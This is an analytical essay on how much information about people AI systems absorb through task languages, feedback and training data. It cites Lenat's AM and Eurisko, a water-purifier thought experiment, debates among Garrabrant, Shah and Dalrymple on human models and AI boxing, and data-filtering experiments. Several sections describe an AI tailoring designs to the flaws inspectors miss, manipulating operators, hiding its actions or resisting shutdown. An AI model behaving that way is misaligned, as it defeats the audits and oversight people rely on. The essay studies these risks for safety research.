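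Deleting a random part of most programs produces an error or nonsense, but in a short Lisp program about lists it quite often produces another idea that mathematicians already valued. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) attributed much of AM's success to this match between the language and the subject. John McCarthy had drawn on the foundations of mathematics when he designed Lisp, so the match was not a coincidence. In terms of the earlier split between vocabulary and message, AM's vocabulary already contained much of what it needed to find good concepts, so small changes were enough.

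The match failed as AM moved away from its starting point. Lenat and Brown thought AM's main limitation was that it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the new fields it entered. It also produced junk, such as an operation that tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third thing. For his next program, Eurisko, Lenat had to build the match in by hand, designing a language for heuristics in which a small change to a rule would usually produce another meaningful rule.

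Critics doubted that AM had shown much. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed it, though he credited the later work with showing that a discovery program needs a close fit between how it writes concepts and what they mean. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and new, but a methodological failure because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain that behaviour. This seems fair. Running the same heuristics on a language less suited to mathematics, for example, would have helped to separate Lisp's contribution from Lenat's.

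### Machines that judge what is interesting

AM chose its own topics, but it did so by rules that Lenat wrote, some of which scored concepts for "interestingness". Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*. A program that follows a mathematician's hindsight about what was worth pursuing is guided partly by human taste, even if every concept it handles is a set.

More recent work has machines learn how to score interestingness. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas et al., 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program starts from basic definitions and takes steps that produce new concepts and conjectures. A language model writes small programs that rate how interesting each concept is. An evolutionary procedure keeps the better programs and saves useful pieces of code for later ones to reuse. The learned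 measures beat several baselines in elementary number theory and finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements.

This is progress on AM, since nobody wrote the winning measures by hand. But the language model that proposed them was trained on a lot of mathematics, and people had explored both fields long ago. The researchers also list as an open problem the automatic invention of production rules, which determine how FERMAT can make new concepts.

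Language models can also judge importance directly. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by combining pairwise comparisons from several models. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. The ranking criteria include historical fame and practical impact, which a model could not apply without information about people.

A system could value definitions without relying on human taste, by measuring how much each one shortens the proofs it already has. If a concept takes 30 symbols to write out, has a one-symbol name and occurs 500 times, defining it saves about 14,500 symbols. "Prime" would probably score well for any mind that does arithmetic. But the score depends on which proofs the system starts with. A system that had worked mostly on long sums might choose definitions that are very good for long sums but that nobody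 else would want. Such a system might find deep mathematics, but a user who wanted a particular theorem would still have to ask for it.

After OpenAI's release, mathematicians disagreed about whether the work was worth doing, though neither side disputed the statements or the proofs. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thought this absurd and compared it to G. H. Hardy asking who had wanted Ramanujan's identities.

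### From theorems to medicines

Mathematics is an unusually easy subject for a language with few human words because, for many purposes, any correct proof will do. A user who asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't have to exclude harmful proofs. But people also want formal proofs they can use and learn from, which is why Avigad and colleagues expect little lasting value from the 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's Claude produced. Asking for a proof that people can understand brings in human categories that a request for any correct proof doesn't need.

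Engineering has fewer tasks for which any correct answer will do. One of October's results is a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which computers use to process sound and images. For an input of n numbers, its running time grows as n times log n raised to a power about one ten-trillionth less than 1. By the formal definition this is faster than the standard method. Yet for an input of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, far more than any computer could store, the difference in growth would save less than a trillionth of the time. The algorithm meets a theorist's request for a faster method, but a phone company making the same request would want one that saves time in practice. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon, but he expects the ideas in these papers to have practical uses eventually.

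Exact rules can also permit things that nobody wanted. In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko's designs in a national championship for a war game called Traveller. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes hundreds of pages of rules, an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, and some fifty factors to consider for each ship. Eurisko won, and it won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules, partly by destroying its own damaged ships so they wouldn't slow the fleet. This was good engineering within the game, but a real navy would have wanted a rule to protect the crews.

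Someone could write a similarly exact task for a purifier, such as designing a valve controller that keeps the tank's pressure below 5 bar. A program could prove that a controller does this in a mathematical model of the tank, and neither the task statement nor the proof would need to mention people. The proof would not show whether the model matches the actual tank, so engineers would have to check that with instruments. If the instruments are good, human interests enter mainly through the choice of 5 bar and through anything the model leaves out, such as where the controller sends the water it releases.

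In medicine, the checking itself involves people. A formal language can state that a drug should raise median survival by three months, but nobody can yet prove this from chemistry, so doctors have to test the drug on patients and decide how much risk those patients may take. Someone also has to choose survival as the goal rather than, say, freedom from pain. If that choice is wrong, the system may find a drug that passes the test but gives patients three extra months they do not want.

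## Whether general human concepts are as risky as models of particular people

A system that searches for drugs to prolong survival needs to know a lot about human bodies, but it doesn't need to know what the hospital's research director would like to hear. If a task language always carries some information about people, its designers need to know which kinds are dangerous.

This matters mainly for specialised systems, because the strongest AI systems of 2026 learn from human writing and so have detailed models of people, whatever vocabulary their users give them.

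### Five kinds of human content

A water purifier could have any of these kinds of information about people:

| | What the purifier has | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The bare word SAFE | A label, and an outside laboratory that reports pass or fail | Stop when the laboratory reports a pass |
| A table of toxic doses | Limits on 90 substances | Reject water that breaks a limit |
| Average human physiology | An account of how the gut, liver and kidneys handle chemicals | Predict whether a new by-product would harm a drinker |
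| General psychology | An account of what people tend to notice, trust and forget | Predict which parts of a report most people will skim |
| A model of this operator | A record of what one inspector believes, checks and approves | Predict whether this inspector will pass a particular report |

The table runs roughly from the least personal information to the most personal, but a purifier could have a model of the operator without anything else in the table. For example, a program trained only on an inspector's past decisions might predict the next one quite well while containing no information about kidneys or people in general. *Thoughts on Human Models* uses a similar program, an accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval, as its example of a human model. The essay also counts models of other aspects of human thinking and behaviour, which would include models of general psychology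 but apparently not of the liver.

### Auditing a transit system

Kumar and Garrabrant's mass transit example shows how a system that models people could tailor a design to win inspectors' approval. The developers first test their AI system on invented city data in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and then on much stranger data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting measurements and arguments.

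What people approve after a limited look can still differ from what they want on reflection, and the audit measures only approval. If a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, a system that models approval may well produce the bad design. The essay compares this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's marks rise, they become a worse guide to what the student knows.

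An audit can become uninformative if the system can predict which flaws the inspectors miss. Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and inspectors pass 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes is then about 90% likely to be good. But if the system predicts which flaws the inspectors miss, and its bad designs contain only those flaws, the inspectors pass 95% of the bad designs too. A design that passes is then only 50% likely to be good, the same as before the audit.

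To do this, a system needs to predict how inspectors will behave. A model of these particular inspectors would work best, but general psychology would also help, such as the fact that most people skim appendices. Knowledge of toxic doses and physiology normally doesn't help, unless the audit relies on the body. For example, if the only check on a purifier is a customer tasting the water, physiology is enough, because it covers which poisons people can't taste.

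Bad designs can also pass an audit when the system has no model of humans. Developers who reject a design will usually adjust the system and try again, and if each bad design has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem but think it is much weaker than the one human models create. Repeated audits select among a handful of designs, whereas a system with a model of its inspectors can test thousands of candidates on the model before submitting one.

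A critic replied in the comments that a system can't satisfy people's preferences without some information about them, so no useful audit is fully independent. That seems right, but the information needed for good transit is mostly about where people travel and what injures them, and it needn't include what inspectors overlook. The critic also thought that independent audits matter far less than training the system to do what people want, which is harder to dispute.

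### Reversed signs and manipulation

Developers who know how to build a safe system may still make programming mistakes, so Kumar and Garrabrant want designs close to the intended one to be safe too. They argue that faulty behaviour is more dangerous when it depends on what people care about.

Their simplest example is a reversed sign, which makes a system minimise the score it should maximise. If the score counts solved puzzles, the faulty system solves none. But if a purifier's score comes from the table of toxic doses, the faulty system will add lead if it can get any. Given knowledge of physiology as well, it could search for poisons that the table doesn't list. So the danger requires no psychology and can arise from the table alone, which would be almost useless for fooling an auditor. The same critic was unconvinced, because the example assumes that developers would give a powerful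 system a formula for human values that nobody could later correct. A laboratory would catch the mistake in an ordinary purifier's first sample.

Manipulation requires different information. A faulty system might try to break into secure computers, hide what it is doing or persuade its operators not to switch it off. A good psychological model makes all of these much easier because it can predict the mistakes people will make and the loopholes they will overlook. The critic agreed with this part of the argument.

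A model of one operator is more useful for manipulation than general psychology, but a system that converses with the operator may be able to build such a model quickly from general psychology. Suppose the system knows that inspectors fall into eight equally common psychological types. It could identify the operator's type with three well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A designer who allows both general psychology and a memory of past conversations has therefore probably allowed a model of the operator too, even if unintentionally.

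The essay also discusses threats. If a system's goal is to keep people healthy, a blackmailer could threaten to poison a reservoir unless the system meets a demand. The system would need at least a crude grasp of psychology to understand the threat, but its goals would also have to cover the people drinking the water, so the danger depends on its goals as well as its knowledge. The critic would happily accept this risk in return for a system with good goals. Another commenter answered that such a system could still handle threats badly, and that it is better if one failure doesn't lead to a worse one.

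Two further concerns apply only to very detailed models. A model of a person might be so complete that it can suffer, or it might contain something that pursues its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase the second risk only slightly. Neither concern is a reason to avoid a table of doses, or even statistics about how people read reports.

### What an overseer can tell apart

By 2021 Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI, thought the essay had left out his best reason for avoiding human models, which he explained in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to tell, by looking inside a superintelligent system, whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But he had no hope of telling whether a system was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them, so he wanted to forbid both.

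If he is right, general psychology is about as risky as a model of the operator, because an overseer who finds one of them can't tell what the system will use it for. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder the closer a task is to manipulation.

Garrabrant's reasoning doesn't extend so easily to physiology. When a system calculates how quickly a kidney removes lead, the calculation resembles the rest of its chemistry, and an overseer could probably learn to recognise it. In some parts of medicine, however, physiology and psychology overlap. Unlike a purifier, a system that designs antidepressants needs an account of what lifts people's moods, which is also useful for flattering them.

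### The task and the feedback

Garrabrant suggested that overseers might check for something like mutual information between a system and people. He added that he didn't mean this as the actual measure and that the right concept may not have been invented yet. Another participant proposed leaving out whatever follows from physics and other background facts.

A more basic problem with counting bits is that it ignores what the bits are about. If a purifier is hiding a failure, one bit recording whether the operator reads past the first page of a report could be far more useful to it than the whole 2,700-bit table of limits.

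Shah preferred to describe how much a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10. He claimed that a system's position depends mainly on its task, and much less on the source of its feedback. On this view, people could train a physics system without it learning much about them, while a system that writes advertisements would have to model people regardless of who trained it.

Garrabrant replied that the effect depends on what people give feedback about. If they judge only results, such as whether a predicted protein structure matches the measured one, their judgments can be fairly independent of human psychology. But if they also judge how the system reached its answer, the system learns about their sense of good reasoning too. Shah accepted this and said he had started the conversation with a stronger claim. He guessed that feedback on process might multiply the human information in a physics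 system by 10, but increase it by only about 1% in a marketing system. These figures were illustrations, and he said at the time that he had made up the 10.

A purifier could pick up human information in the same way. With a reward from a lead sensor it learns about lead, but if the reward comes from the operator's ratings of its reports, every rating is a training example of what that operator approves of. The purifier could acquire a model of the operator even if its task language had only three slots and no evaluative words. The feedback may therefore matter more than the vocabulary for the most dangerous kind of human content.

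A system that gets no feedback on its process may learn to reason in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant regarded this as a different kind of risk and didn't claim to know which was greater.

Shah thought systems without human models could almost certainly do useful science in some areas, and gave AlphaFold as an example. But he would have bet against such a system reasoning well across all of science, because learning general reasoning from people is so much easier than rediscovering it. He also expected leaving out human models to offer less protection as systems improved. A science system slightly more capable than people would find it hard to deceive them without a model of them. A vastly more capable one might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, discover people and learn very quickly how to deceive them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach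 forever.

### A world built by octopuses

Dalrymple has proposed a much stricter standard. Developers would train a system only on inputs that would be as likely in our universe as in one where octopus-like organosilicon minds had built the system and atoms obeyed the Bohr model. (The Bohr model, from 1913, has electrons circling the nucleus in fixed orbits and is wrong about most of chemistry.) A system trained this way could not work out which universe it was in, let alone what its operators were like.

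Records of a program playing Go against itself meet the standard. Dalrymple also suggested a simulator of Newtonian physics with semi-rigid objects of random shapes, which would be more useful for engineering but possibly riskier. The bare word SAFE could pass if the designer replaced it with a number. A table of doses toxic to humans fails, but the purifier would fail even without the table, because the facts about water and lead are facts about our universe. The standard therefore excludes ordinary chemistry as well as psychology.

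The reason for such strictness is that a capable system can infer things nobody told it. Dalrymple argued that if a computation always gives the same output for the same input, nothing inside it can learn about its surroundings except through the inputs. To ensure this, developers would have to remove clocks, network connections and sources of randomness, and use error-correcting memory.

One commenter pointed out that the way computers represent fractions leaks a few bits of information about the people who chose the format. Another raised cosmic rays, which occasionally flip a bit in memory. Dalrymple replied with a study of large computing clusters that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours, so even the highest fault rate would average only 0.06 faults over the whole run. A random fault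 would also carry almost no information about life on Earth. This part of the proposal seems sound, so the main difficulty is the inputs.

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, an online essay from December 2022, claimed that developers could isolate a system in this way with no loss of performance. One commenter objected that hardly any useful engineering would meet the standard. To design a faster chip, a system has to know in detail how current factories work and what tools are available. It also needs a description of what counts as a working chip, preferably with some discussion in English of the trade-offs. Only a few very narrow parts of that job would be the same in another universe.

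The essay's defender thought that human technology was a fairly safe subject and that even the human economy might be acceptable. The commenter pointed out that this contradicts the octopus standard, since the clothing industry would look different if we lived underwater. The defender conceded that losing performance might be a big concern but still wanted to test how much an isolated system could do. Another participant noted that the format and range of even abstract science problems would reveal something about human technology and psychology.

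The commenter's objection is convincing for chips and would apply to nearly all of medicine, but it doesn't show that useful systems need to know psychology. Most of what a chip designer needs to know is about machines and materials, and a less strict rule could allow that while excluding knowledge of how people think. Such a rule would be harder to enforce, because documents about factories also describe the people who run them.

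### Removing a subject from the training data

Recent experiments have tested whether developers can keep a language model from learning a subject by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stricter filter discarded every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and about 9% in a shorter final stage.

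Always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test would score 46%, so the team used a stricter version in which a model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on this version, and their general abilities did not decline. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models that had received safeguards only after their main training.

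In *Deep Ignorance*, though, the filtered models could still use information they were given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A purifier trained on nothing about people could similarly use the information in a long complaint from its operator. This is a good reason to combine filtered training data with a restricted task language. Each sentence in the three-slot language carries only about 11 bits, so it can hold little description of anyone, although thousands of requests could add up.

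Filtering can also separate closely related subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine while trying to keep the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for example, picked up basic French from short phrases in otherwise English documents.

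The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, a model trained on unfiltered text needed about one 7,000th of the computing power to match the filtered model's performance on medical writing. With document filtering, it needed about one 30th. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology or in subjects outside science. Filtering also became more effective as the models got larger, which is encouraging for using it on more capable systems.

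Medicine is close to the "average human physiology" row of the purifier's table, so both experiments suggest that developers can remove a fairly well-defined body of facts. But Rathi and Radford trained their models on web pages about every other subject, so the models lost much of their knowledge of physiology and presumably kept whatever they had learned about psychology. Someone worried about audits and manipulation would want to remove the knowledge of psychology and keep the physiology.

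Neither team tried to remove knowledge of people, which would probably be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Some psychology consists of precise facts, but evidence of how people respond to flattery appears in novels, emails and arguments about football. A filter that caught all of it might have to discard most of the web. Keeping it out afterwards would also be difficult, because text about people is plentiful. By contrast, the team expects a shortage of good data to hinder anyone who wants to restore knowledge of dangerous biology, since the dataset and tests used in this research cost over $200,000 to make.

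### Chemists in the molecules

A developer could train a system only on scientific data instead of web text. This removes most descriptions of people, but the data may still contain traces of the people who produced it. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested this with ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their biological effects. An experienced chemist had prompted the study by glancing at some compounds and recognising one as the work of Stuart Schreiber.

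They trained a classifier to predict which of 1,815 prolific authors had published a molecule, using only its structure. On molecules whose core structures were absent from the training data, its top prediction was correct 27% of the time, and its top five included a correct author 60% of the time. Predicting from how often each author appears would put a correct author in the top five about 0.15% of the time. An "author" here usually stands for a laboratory, because papers list many people, some of whom didn't design any molecules.

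Blevins and Quigley then tested whether a second program could use these guesses to predict which molecules act on which proteins. It received the author probabilities and the identity of the protein, but not the molecule's structure. It scored 0.652, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A similar program that received the structure scored 0.656. Blevins and Quigley conclude that models can do well on this kind of test by learning what chemists were trying to make, without learning much chemistry.

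Their own check makes that conclusion less certain. The author probabilities come from the molecule's structure, and a simple program could reconstruct many structural features from them quite accurately. The second program may therefore have been using chemical information indirectly. Someone also had to supply the authors' names to train the classifier. A model trained only on structures and effects would not learn any names, though it might learn that certain styles of molecule go with certain proteins.

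The experiment is still good evidence that narrow scientific data contains information about particular people. But that information covers only which structures a laboratory prefers and which proteins it studies, which would be hard to use to manipulate anyone. In this respect, a model of particular people can be much less dangerous than a model of general human psychology. The risk would be greater if the training data also recorded which of the system's reports each chemist had signed without changes.
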